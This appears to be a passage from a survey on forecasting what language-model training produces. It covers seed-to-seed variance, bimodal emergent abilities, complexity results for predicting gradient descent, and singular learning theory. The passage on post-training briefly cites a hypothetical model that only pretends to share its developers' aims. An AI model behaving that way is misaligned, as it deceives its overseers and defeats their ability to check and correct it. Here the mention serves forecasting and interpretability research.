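Most of these experiments used small vision networks. Wider, shallower networks and a slower initial rise in the learning rate made training more stable, but never entirely stable at the start. Kwok and colleagues studied language models only during fine-tuning. Earlier changes again had larger effects, but models pretrained for longer were sometimes less stable.

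The copies also reached similar accuracy, so models that end in different valleys can still have similar capabilities. Researchers have to train the same language model repeatedly to see how much its capabilities vary from run to run.

### Ten seeds of the same model

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did this with the smaller Pythia models. They trained 45 new models, completing the set of ten seeds at each of five sizes in which Baherwani and colleagues later found sudden gains. The seed determined both the initial weights and the way the text was divided into batches.

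Benchmark scores were mostly consistent from seed to seed. Two of the 50 runs scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both had 410 million weights, and their loss had jumped during training. Statistics of their weights had begun to look unusual well before their scores dropped. But predicting the final score reliably from such statistics required at least 120,000 of the run's 143,000 steps, too late to save much computation.

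The models agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal's group measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If a test has four options per question and two models choose each option equally often, they agree on 25 percent of questions by chance, so a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer on about 62 percent. Someone who fully trained one of these models and used its answers to predict another seed's would be wrong on about 38 percent of questions.

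Small models trained with different seeds disagree on individual questions partly because they often have to guess. More accurate models have less room to disagree, since two models that each score 95 percent must agree on at least 90 percent of the questions. But for a question near the edge of a model's ability, even a complete training run with another seed is a poor predictor of whether the model will answer correctly.

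Scores can also vary by chance in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* reports results for models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens with eight random seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the initial weights differed, while perplexity and HellaSwag scores were relatively stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), models trained with three different seeds differed by 0.5 points in their average score on downstream tasks, but by 1.6 points on BLiMP, a test of grammar. Averaging over several tests cancels some of the random differences, as averaging does in the loss.

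### When models with different seeds agree

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the complete predictions of five seeds at each of the PolyPythias sizes. If one model gives each possible next token a probability p and another gives it q, the difference between them is

KL divergence = Σ p × log(p/q)

This difference can be large even when the losses are equal. Suppose two models both give the correct token a probability of 50 percent. The first gives one wrong token 40 percent and another 10 percent, and the second swaps these two probabilities. Both models have a loss of 0.69 on this token, but the divergence between them is 0.42.

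Fehlauer and colleagues found that the models don't simply become more alike as they train:

| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Rises quickly | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls quickly | How to use the context |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly, mainly in larger models | Further uses of context, including copying with induction heads |

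The loss fell throughout, so the models were all improving between steps 256 and 2,000 even as they grew less alike. Later, larger models converged toward one another faster. The smallest models hardly converged and ended up about as different from one another as they had been before training.

Disagreement was greatest on rare tokens and on content words such as nouns and verbs. Common words like "the" and "of" make up much of any text, so agreement on them keeps the average divergence down. But many facts depend on rare names, so whether a model will know one of these facts probably depends more on the seed than its loss does.

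Longer training seems to make a model's behaviour depend less on its random seed. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a classifier could identify a model's seed from its text, using checkpoints from 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens. The models' behaviour converged with enough training. Seeds can still leave differences in a model's internal values, and *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) could match a trained model to its initial weights by a statistical fingerprint. A forecaster interested only in behaviour may therefore be able to ignore many of these differences.

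### Scores that fall into two groups

Variation between seeds matters most when a model is close to acquiring an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the scores fell into a high group and a low group, with few in between.

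Variation between random seeds can make progress look more abrupt than it is. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they see a jump when one model falls in the low group and the next larger one falls in the high group. With another seed, the jump can appear at a different size or not at all. Across all seeds, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size.

If a fraction q of runs succeed, the average score is

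average = q × (score of successful runs) + (1 − q) × (score of failed runs)

Suppose half the runs score 90 percent and the other half score zero. A forecast of 45 percent matches the average but is wrong by 45 points for every run. In Shmueli's breakdown of forecasting error, this error is the part that no formula can remove without taking the seed into account. Even if 95 percent of runs succeed, the standard deviation is about 20 points. A more useful forecast would give the probability of success and the expected score of a successful run.

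Zhao and colleagues couldn't afford to train hundreds of large language models from scratch, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained model with half a billion weights, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most of the models scored near zero. With 10 percent, some scored near zero and the rest 25 percent or more. With more than 20 percent, all 80 performed at about the level of guessing or better. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, 10 percent was enough to get this result.

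A score near zero on a test with four options means that the model didn't produce valid answers. This experiment therefore shows that relearning a test's format can depend on chance, but it doesn't show that knowledge or reasoning can.

The two groups also appeared in the models' loss on the MMLU answers, so the scoring method didn't create them. But the distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, with no sign that the models differed so much on the test.

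A grammar experiment produced an even sharper split. The models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The example questions in the training data fitted two rules. One rule, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, and the other relies on word order. The rules give different results for a sentence such as "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move". The training data included such statements, but only the test asked the models to turn them into questions.

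When 90 percent of the other training sentences favoured the correct rule, most six-layer models scored 100 percent on the test, but some scored zero. Three-layer models all scored around 70 percent, because they followed neither rule consistently. The score of a single run was therefore harder to predict for the larger models, even though they applied a rule more consistently. Since both rules fit the training questions equally well, success on those questions doesn't show which rule a model has learned.

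The timing of an ability can be random too, as Baherwani and colleagues found for the attention patterns behind copying and similar skills.

Forecasts of probabilities are harder to make and to check. If the true chance of success is 50 percent, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of 16 percentage points, and one from 80 runs has an error of nearly 6. Developers usually train their largest model once, so they could check such forecasts only by collecting many of them and seeing, for example, whether events given a 70 percent chance happened about 70 percent of the time. Extrapolating the success rate from smaller models is also risky. In the addition task, highly successful runs first appeared in networks with three layers, so the success rate of shallower networks would not have predicted them.

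### A logic circuit built from training examples

A forecaster who knows the seed and every detail of the arithmetic could in principle compute the exact result, but doing so could still take as long as the training. Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2019) proved in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* that some questions about training are extremely hard to answer, even for a very simple learner.

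Their learner is a linear classifier. It has a list of weights w, reads an example x with a label y of +1 or −1, and updates its weights only if it was wrong or not confident enough. With a learning rate of 1, the rule is:

- If y(w·x) is less than 1, add yx to w.
- If y(w·x) is greater than 1, leave w unchanged.

Because the update depends on a condition, training can carry out logical operations. Let a weight of +1 stand for true, −1 for false and 0 for a value not yet computed. A NAND gate gives false if both its inputs are true, and true otherwise. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates, so it is enough to show that training examples can act as a NAND gate.

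The first two weights hold the inputs, the third starts at 0, and every example has the label +1. The gate then works as follows:

1. The example (0, 0, −1) gives w·x = 0. This is less than 1, so the third weight becomes −1.
2. The example (−2, −2, −2) gives w·x = −2 × (sum of the three weights). This is less than 1 only if both inputs are true, and in that case 2 is subtracted from each weight.
3. Four more examples set the first two weights back to 0.
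4. The example (0, 0, 2) adds 2 to the third weight, which now holds the answer.

| Inputs | w·x in step 2 | Third weight after step 2 | Final third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | 6 | −1 | +1 (true) |
| false, true | 2 | −1 | +1 (true) |
| true, false | 2 | −1 | +1 (true) |
| true, true | −2 | −3 | −1 (false) |

The gate erases its inputs, so Chatziafratis and colleagues first use additional examples to copy the inputs to spare weights. They place the examples for many gates one after another, so that one pass over the dataset evaluates a whole circuit. The last examples copy the circuit's output back to its input, so the next pass over the same data applies the circuit again.

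A circuit with 100 output bits can go through as many as 2¹⁰⁰ different outputs, or about 10³⁰, before it repeats itself. Chatziafratis and colleagues prove that determining whether the first weight ever becomes positive, if training continues in this way, is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for solving a PSPACE-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, including finding out who wins a generalized version of chess. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

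The theorem is about weights, but it also applies to behaviour. The classifier labels an input by the sign of w·x, so the first weight is positive exactly when the classifier gives the input (1, 0, 0, …) a positive label. Predicting whether the classifier will ever give that input a positive label is therefore just as hard in the worst case. The theorem also extends to neural networks with one hidden layer.

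### Runs of a fixed length

Because the question includes the word "ever", it covers an astronomical number of training steps. Real runs stop, and anyone can find the result of a run of fixed length by carrying it out. Language models are trained on most of their text about once, so the difficulty of predicting a single pass is more relevant to them.

Chatziafratis and colleagues briefly remark that predicting the exact result of one pass is P-complete. A single processor can solve such a problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), but extra processors probably can't speed it up much. If any P-complete problem had a very fast parallel solution, so would every problem that a single processor can solve in polynomial time, which few computer scientists expect.

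The remark wasn't applied to forecasting, but it implies that even a run of fixed length probably has no general shortcut through parallel computing. OLMo 2 7B went through 928,646 updates one after another. More processors can make each update faster, but they don't shorten the sequence. A very fast parallel method would replace a sequence of a million steps with perhaps a few hundred stages. If the widely held conjecture is right, no method can do this for every dataset and still predict the exact result.

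Some learners have a shortcut. If the loss is a quadratic function of the weights, the update for each training example multiplies the list of weights, with a 1 appended, by a fixed matrix. Suppose developers repeat 1,000 examples a million times. Instead of making a billion updates, a forecaster can multiply the 1,000 matrices together once and raise the product to the millionth power by repeated squaring, which takes about 40 more multiplications. Chatziafratis and colleagues point out that their construction can't work for such learners, because combining linear steps can't produce a NAND gate, which is nonlinear.

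Chatziafratis and colleagues proposed this method for simple models such as least squares. For OLMo 2 7B, each matrix would be as large as the Hessian, which is far too large to store. The quadratic approximations that Meterez's group tested were also accurate only late in training, so this shortcut could cover at most the end of a run.

### Finding the best weights is a different problem

Other theorems show that training a neural network is hard, but they concern finding the best possible weights. In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved that deciding whether any weights bring a network's error below a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Their proof uses specially designed networks, exact arithmetic and an exact threshold, and they regard the result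 as an indication of practical difficulty, not conclusive evidence of it.

*Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) replaces exact numbers with numbers of limited length, as in a real computer. The problem is then NP-complete for networks with ReLU activations, so there is still no known fast method that always works. But computing a single gradient step for such a network takes only polynomial time.

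Forecasters want to know about the weights that a particular training run will reach, which needn't be the best possible ones. Gradient descent can reach the run's weights easily even if finding the best weights is computationally intractable.

Even when a problem is easy, the steps an algorithm takes to solve it can be very hard to predict. The simplex method is a standard way to solve linear programs, which are problems of maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) cites a proof that the steps of this method can carry out any PSPACE computation, although other methods solve linear programs in polynomial time.

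### How much of this applies to real training?

The obvious objection is that the theorem describes adversarially constructed datasets rather than ordinary training data. In the circuit construction, someone chooses every example and its position. Shuffling the examples would break the gates, and web text in random order looks nothing like such a dataset.

Random data alone doesn't remove the problem. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that stochastic gradient descent, using one random example at a time, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, even with a little noise in the updates. They design the initial weights so that the updates carry out the algorithm. Welper (2020), in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, designs the architecture instead, adding a hand-built extension to an ordinary network so that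 gradient descent on the extended network carries out the steps of any chosen training algorithm.

Language models have standard architectures and random initial weights, so none of these constructions describes them. Abbe and Sandon also show that the imitation fails for some tasks when the batches are large and the updates are noisy. In one such task, the answer is whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the input bits is odd or even, and the learner has to find the subset. An algorithm can do this efficiently with algebra, but a guess that is wrong by a single bit predicts no better than chance, so the average gradient contains almost no useful signal. Language models train on large batches too, but the result describes how difficulty grows with the size of the problem and doesn't determine whether OLMo 2 7B's batches of 1,024 sequences are large enough for it to apply.

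A system that can perform very hard computations can still behave simply in nearly every case. *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* (2026) proves this for the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x with ax(1 − x). The rule can carry out any computation for exceptional values of a, but for almost every value it can't. Nobody has proved anything comparable about neural networks, so it is unknown whether ordinary training runs are hard to predict in the sense of the theorem.

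Noise can also make a system's long-run statistics easier to predict. *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2012) gives the example of a weather forecaster who may not know whether it will rain on Wednesday but can still give a good distribution of temperatures for a date next year. In some systems without noise, no algorithm can calculate such statistics. Braverman and colleagues proved that adding a little random noise at each step makes the statistics computable, because the noise disrupts the precise states that a computation embedded in the system needs.

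That only loosely supports forecasting a distribution over seeds, because the theorem concerns systems that have settled into a steady state, and language-model training stops long before that. The calculation can also become very large as the number of dimensions grows. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) gives an upper limit on the calculation time for noisy systems, but only for a constant number of dimensions, and a language model has billions. Braverman and colleagues suspect that a noisy system can still do any computation that fits in the memory the noise leaves intact, and such a large network could have a great deal of that memory.

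The circuit construction itself gives the best reason for optimism. In the version that keeps the weights small, the loss approaches its minimum and the weights approach the values that achieve it. A forecaster could therefore predict the loss quite accurately by solving an easy optimization problem, without knowing which bits the weights' tiny remaining movements encode. Scaling laws provide similar evidence for real language models, since Marin's forecast came within 0.2 percent of the final loss without following any of the large run's updates.

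### Are capabilities more like the loss or like a single weight?

Many benchmark scores, like the loss, usually change little from seed to seed. They average over hundreds or thousands of questions, and Bhagia's group predicted several of them to within 2 points. A shortcut clearly exists for these scores, at least when small models already do better than chance.

If an ability appears in only some seeds, its probability may still change smoothly with size and data, which would make the probability predictable even though the result of a single run isn't. To predict that result, a forecaster would have to find out which way the run goes during its most sensitive stage. Kwok's experiments suggest that this stage comes early, at least in small vision networks, so training only the first part of the run might remove much of the uncertainty with a fraction of the compute. But the training maps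 in PolyPythias became reliable only near the end, so it isn't clear that anyone could predict the result from an early checkpoint.

Agreement between seeds doesn't guarantee a shortcut either. Every correct program for the billionth digit of pi gives the same digit, but that doesn't make the digit faster to compute. Likewise, all ten seeds of the larger Pythia models learned to copy a string, but researchers discovered the mechanism by examining trained networks. Training several seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance, but it doesn't show how much computation a forecast would need.

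The hardest behaviour to predict is a rare one that depends on a single odd prompt. There is no averaging over many prompts, and a small difference in the weights may decide whether the behaviour occurs, much as the sign of one weight decides the classifier's answer. The success of scaling laws is no evidence that such behaviour can be predicted, though the theorems don't prove that it is unpredictable in ordinary language models.

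## What would a complete mechanistic theory of training have to contain?

The complexity theorems leave open whether a theory could predict an ordinary language model's capabilities. Such a theory would have to trace how regularities in the text lead training to build certain mechanisms, and how those mechanisms produce answers on a test. This requires seven kinds of knowledge. For induction heads, the best-studied mechanism, researchers have at least a fragment of each:

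| What the theory needs | What exists for induction heads |
|---|---|
| The statistics of the text that matter | How often tokens repeat within a context, and how often the same token follows them |
| What the network learns from the text, and when | A timing formula fitted to 35 models |
| A definition of the mechanism | An attention score on a random string that appears twice |
| Rules for how mechanisms compete and combine | Small models of the race between memorizing and copying from the prompt |
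| The effect on a test | A higher probability for a name seen before; researchers dispute the effect on learning from examples |
| The role of chance | A spread of 2 to 16 percent in timing between seeds |
| A cheap calculation | Simple arithmetic, once somebody has trained the 35 models |

The rows depend on one another. For example, the timing formula does not apply to a text with too few reliable repeats. For a skill such as debugging a program, nearly every row would be blank.

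### A description of the text

A theory can't process trillions of tokens individually, so it needs to summarize the text with a short list of properties. The list is complete if any two datasets with the same listed properties produce models that match on whatever the forecaster wants to predict. For Saxe's linear networks with uncorrelated inputs, the correlations between inputs and outputs are such a list.

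Nobody knows what the list for natural text contains. Counting longer and longer strings won't produce it, because most possible strings never occur and a model has to treat many of them as alike. The theory has to specify which strings a model treats as alike.

Simon and colleagues leave open what the smallest sufficient set of statistics is, and whether it differs between models and between stages of training. The question about stages already has a partial answer, since the Pythia models learned how common each token is before they learned much about context. Simon and colleagues also list regularities that many datasets share, such as word frequencies that follow a power law. These may help explain why one training method works on so many kinds of data, but a forecaster comparing two datasets needs to know how they differ.

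Training on Spanish should help a model more with Portuguese than with chess notation. The constants tᵢⱼ in a data-mixing law measure this help, but developers have to train models on various mixtures to find them. A theory of text would let developers calculate the constants directly from the text. Without one, a forecaster is like the language models tested in *ArchitectureIQ*, which mostly gave the same answer when only the data changed.

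Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, considers data the most important ingredient of training. Different architectures often form very similar internal representations when trained on the same data, whereas training one architecture on two datasets gives completely different models. Mayilvahanan's experiments support this view. Changing the training text altered the relation between loss and test results far more than replacing a transformer with Mamba.

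Simon and colleagues conclude that the field needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it. Theorists have developed sophisticated mathematics for networks and optimizers, but it explains little about the strongest language models. The missing complexity may be in the data, although the failure of one kind of theory doesn't show that another would succeed, and a compact explanation may not exist at all. How a model generalizes must also depend on the learner, since a program that always predicts "the" learns nothing from any corpus.

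### A rule for what the network learns

More than one function usually fits the training data, as in the grammar experiment by Zhao and Qin's group. A theory therefore needs to rank the functions that a given architecture and optimizer could learn, and to predict when in training one replaces another.

Many theorists expect the ranking to favour simple functions, but they disagree on how to measure simplicity. Simon and colleagues mention the length of the shortest program, the size of the circuit and the size of the weights as candidates. Program length can't be enough on its own, because a one-line rule such as the one in Abbe and Sandon's odd-or-even task can be very hard to learn from average gradients.

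Developmental interpretability, a research programme that studies how structure forms inside networks during training, takes its measure of simplicity from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. The measure depends on how many settings of the weights work almost equally well. Take all the weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks as

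volume ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. For a single weight w and a loss of w², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum cover a length of 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. The second loss is flatter around its minimum, and its solution counts as simpler in the theory.

The theory then treats training as Bayesian learning, which gives each region of possible weights a probability based on how well it fits n examples and how much volume it has. Leaving out smaller terms, the most probable region is the one with the lowest free energy:

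free energy = nL + λ log n

L is the lowest average loss in the region. Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are 579 and 845, so the simple solution is favored because its free energy is lower. With 100,000 examples, they are 51,115 and 50,576, so the complex solution is favored. The switch happens at about 43,000 examples. Wurgaft's formula for the switch from generalizing to memorizing describes a similar trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

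Hoogland acknowledges that the theory describes Bayesian learning, whereas real models learn by stochastic gradient descent, so researchers have to test whether its predictions carry over. The theory is also hard to use for forecasting because the loss L and the learning coefficient λ describe particular regions of a network's weights, and nobody can yet list the relevant regions for an untrained language model. Researchers generally estimate λ by sampling around weights that training has already reached.

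The rule might not depend on every detail of the network. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with quite different architectures that turned the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. They also describe a common belief among theorists, which they name the Discretization Hypothesis, that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, much as the grid in a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere. If this is true, a theory could solve the infinite case and then correct for finite size. Evidence that finite size has a general benefit that can't be obtained any other way would refute the hypothesis.

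### Mechanisms that a computer can recognize

To check a forecast of a mechanism, researchers need a definition of it that a computer can apply to any network, without a person judging whether the result looks meaningful. The attention score for induction heads meets this requirement, but most concepts are much harder to define. Simon and colleagues give the example of distinguishing cats from dogs, which nobody can do with a formula based on pixel values.

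Interpretability researchers often assume that concepts correspond to directions in a network's activations, that each mechanism occupies particular components, that only a few mechanisms matter for any one input, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. Simon and colleagues want a theory of training to show when these assumptions hold. If mechanisms don't occupy particular components, for instance, it makes no sense to predict which layer one will form in.

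Attempts to identify the basic units have given inconsistent results. Teams that mapped the concepts in the same model reported different maps, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. But Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the AI company Goodfire in October 2026, argues that the network's neurons are the right units. The essay estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main function, and another 7 percent have two related functions.

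The essay reports that in small versions of an image network, a single neuron detected cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Neurons also began to detect related features during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". If language models generally develop this way, a small model's neurons would be coarser versions of a large model's, and proxy runs could help forecast mechanisms as well as losses.

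The essay has drawn both enthusiasm and doubt. The commentary *I Can See Everything* calls it solid but partly overstated, and warns against comparing its 90 percent directly with the 1.7 percent that an earlier project found interpretable. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes objections reported by *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and the essay's 90 percent measure different things, because knowing that a neuron responds to the *Titanic* doesn't explain how a model uses that neuron to answer a question about maritime law.

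A description of a network can also seem nearly complete while leaving out a lot. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes another Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Hoffmann's formula puts Gopher's loss 2.4 percent above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla was clearly more capable. A description that matches a network's loss to within 2.9 percent could therefore miss some important abilities.

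### How mechanisms compete and combine

Mechanisms affect one another's growth, so even a complete list of those that training on a text could produce would not be enough to predict which ones a trained model will have. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient raises the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token.

Suppose a model has memorized common phrases, and a copying mechanism would help predict the same tokens. The gradient pushes up the correct token's logit in proportion to one minus the token's probability. If memorization already gives that token a probability of 0.9 rather than 0.5, the push is 0.1 rather than 0.5, so under plain gradient descent the copying mechanism at first grows about a fifth as fast. Other mechanisms depend on each other. In Zucchet's toy model, attention can't improve until the network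 has begun to learn what to do with the token it attends to.

A theory needs general rules for how mechanisms interact, because measuring each interaction would take too long. A thousand mechanisms form 499,500 pairs, and some abilities may require several mechanisms at once. Existing formulas cover only a few known strategies, mostly in small networks trained on artificial tasks.

### From mechanisms to test results

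Test scores also depend on the prompt, the answer format and how much probability the wrong answers receive. The theory therefore needs a function that takes a model's mechanisms and a prompt and returns a probability for each possible answer. No general method can derive these probabilities from the mechanisms for ordinary exam questions, even when the trained network is available.

A network can represent something without using it. Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether artificially changing that feature will steer the model's behaviour. A forecast would therefore have to include both the mechanisms and the connections between them.

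The function also has to account for post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to figures from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan in the IT之家 news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

Hoogland points out that two models can behave identically on the training data but differently once people use them. For example, one might share its developers' aims while the other only pretends to. No average over the training data can distinguish these models, so a forecaster would have to know which mechanisms produce the good behaviour.

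### Chance and cost

For abilities that appear with some seeds and not others, the theory has to give probabilities, whereas learning mechanics concentrates on average behaviour.

A theory would also have to identify which properties the random seed affects. Larger and better models tend to have more similar internal representations, but Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which this apparent convergence depended heavily on how the researchers measured similarity. A forecaster needs a measure that shows whether two models will have the same abilities.

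The whole calculation must also take less computation than training, but that limit still allows extensive analysis of the text. Training OLMo 2 7B took about 41 billion operations per token, so a forecaster could perform a billion operations on every token with only 2.4 percent of that computation.

Calculating the course of training is harder. Following a central flow, for example, takes more computation than training does. A theory that takes less computation than training would need a small set of summary quantities whose equations involve only those quantities and the statistics of the text. Saxe's equation for the strength of a pattern has this form, since it involves only the current and final strengths. Nobody has found such a set for a transformer trained on natural text, and the complexity results make it unlikely that one exists for every possible dataset.

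### How much are researchers trying to explain?

Learning mechanics aims to provide only part of a complete theory. Simon and colleagues want it to start from first principles, make quantitative predictions, and describe training, internal representations and final weights together. They also want it to be simple, useful to engineers and explicit about where it fails. They say it should not try to describe everything, because a fully detailed theory would be as complex as the system it describes.

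Some proponents of learning mechanics compare it to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. Their ten open problems, which they expect a theory to be able to solve within a decade, include calculating scaling exponents in advance, eliminating hyperparameters and defining features mathematically. Solving the first two of these would greatly improve forecasts of the loss. But even a successful theory of averages would not identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so an auditor looking for a hidden dangerous behaviour would need other tools.

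The practical benefits so far are modest. The clearest is the transfer of hyperparameters from small models to large ones, and its main rule can be derived from a network with just two layers of weights. Simon and colleagues say theory has also led to new optimizers and methods of data attribution. They expect explanations of parts of the training process to be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model. They answer the objection that decades of work have produced no general theory by arguing that large networks are recent, experiments on them are quick, and major sciences have usually taken decades to develop.

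Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team originally aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proven difficult, and the team also wants to investigate recent misbehaviour and monitor models that increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. It still aims to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

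*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal, citing progress towards simpler circuits that still describe the network faithfully. The changes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind show that full explanations won't arrive soon enough for the teams' immediate needs, but not that such explanations are impossible.

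### Do researchers have to explain trained networks first?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares training a model to growing a plant. Developers set the conditions for growth but can't predict the exact structure that results. Early interpretability researchers hoped to change this. A paper by Elhage and colleagues, quoted by testingthewaters, suggests that reverse-engineering transformers might eventually help to anticipate the safety problems of models not yet built.

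Forecasters have to know what to look for, which is one reason to start with trained networks. Simon and colleagues credit discoveries such as induction heads with giving theorists concrete things to explain. Checking a forecast also requires explaining the trained network, to confirm that the predicted mechanism formed and produces the predicted behaviour.

However, many successful forecasts were made without explaining how a trained network works. Scaling laws predict the loss without reference to mechanisms. Wurgaft's group derived the two possible strategies from the structure of the task, and Muşat's group derived its 19 numbers from the symmetries of the data.

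Simon and colleagues suggest that a network's mechanisms may be easiest to understand through the training process that produced them, just as anatomy is easier to understand through evolution. Even a perfect explanation of one network wouldn't show what training on a different dataset would have produced.

Whether researchers must understand trained networks before they can predict the results of training depends on what they want to predict. They don't need to do this first to predict the loss, or to predict how a network will solve a simple task whose possible strategies they can write down in advance. To predict the mechanisms in a language model, they will probably need a vocabulary of known mechanisms and a number of well-understood examples. But they don't need to explain any network completely, since researchers could study how induction heads form while most of what happens in the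 same models was still unexplained.
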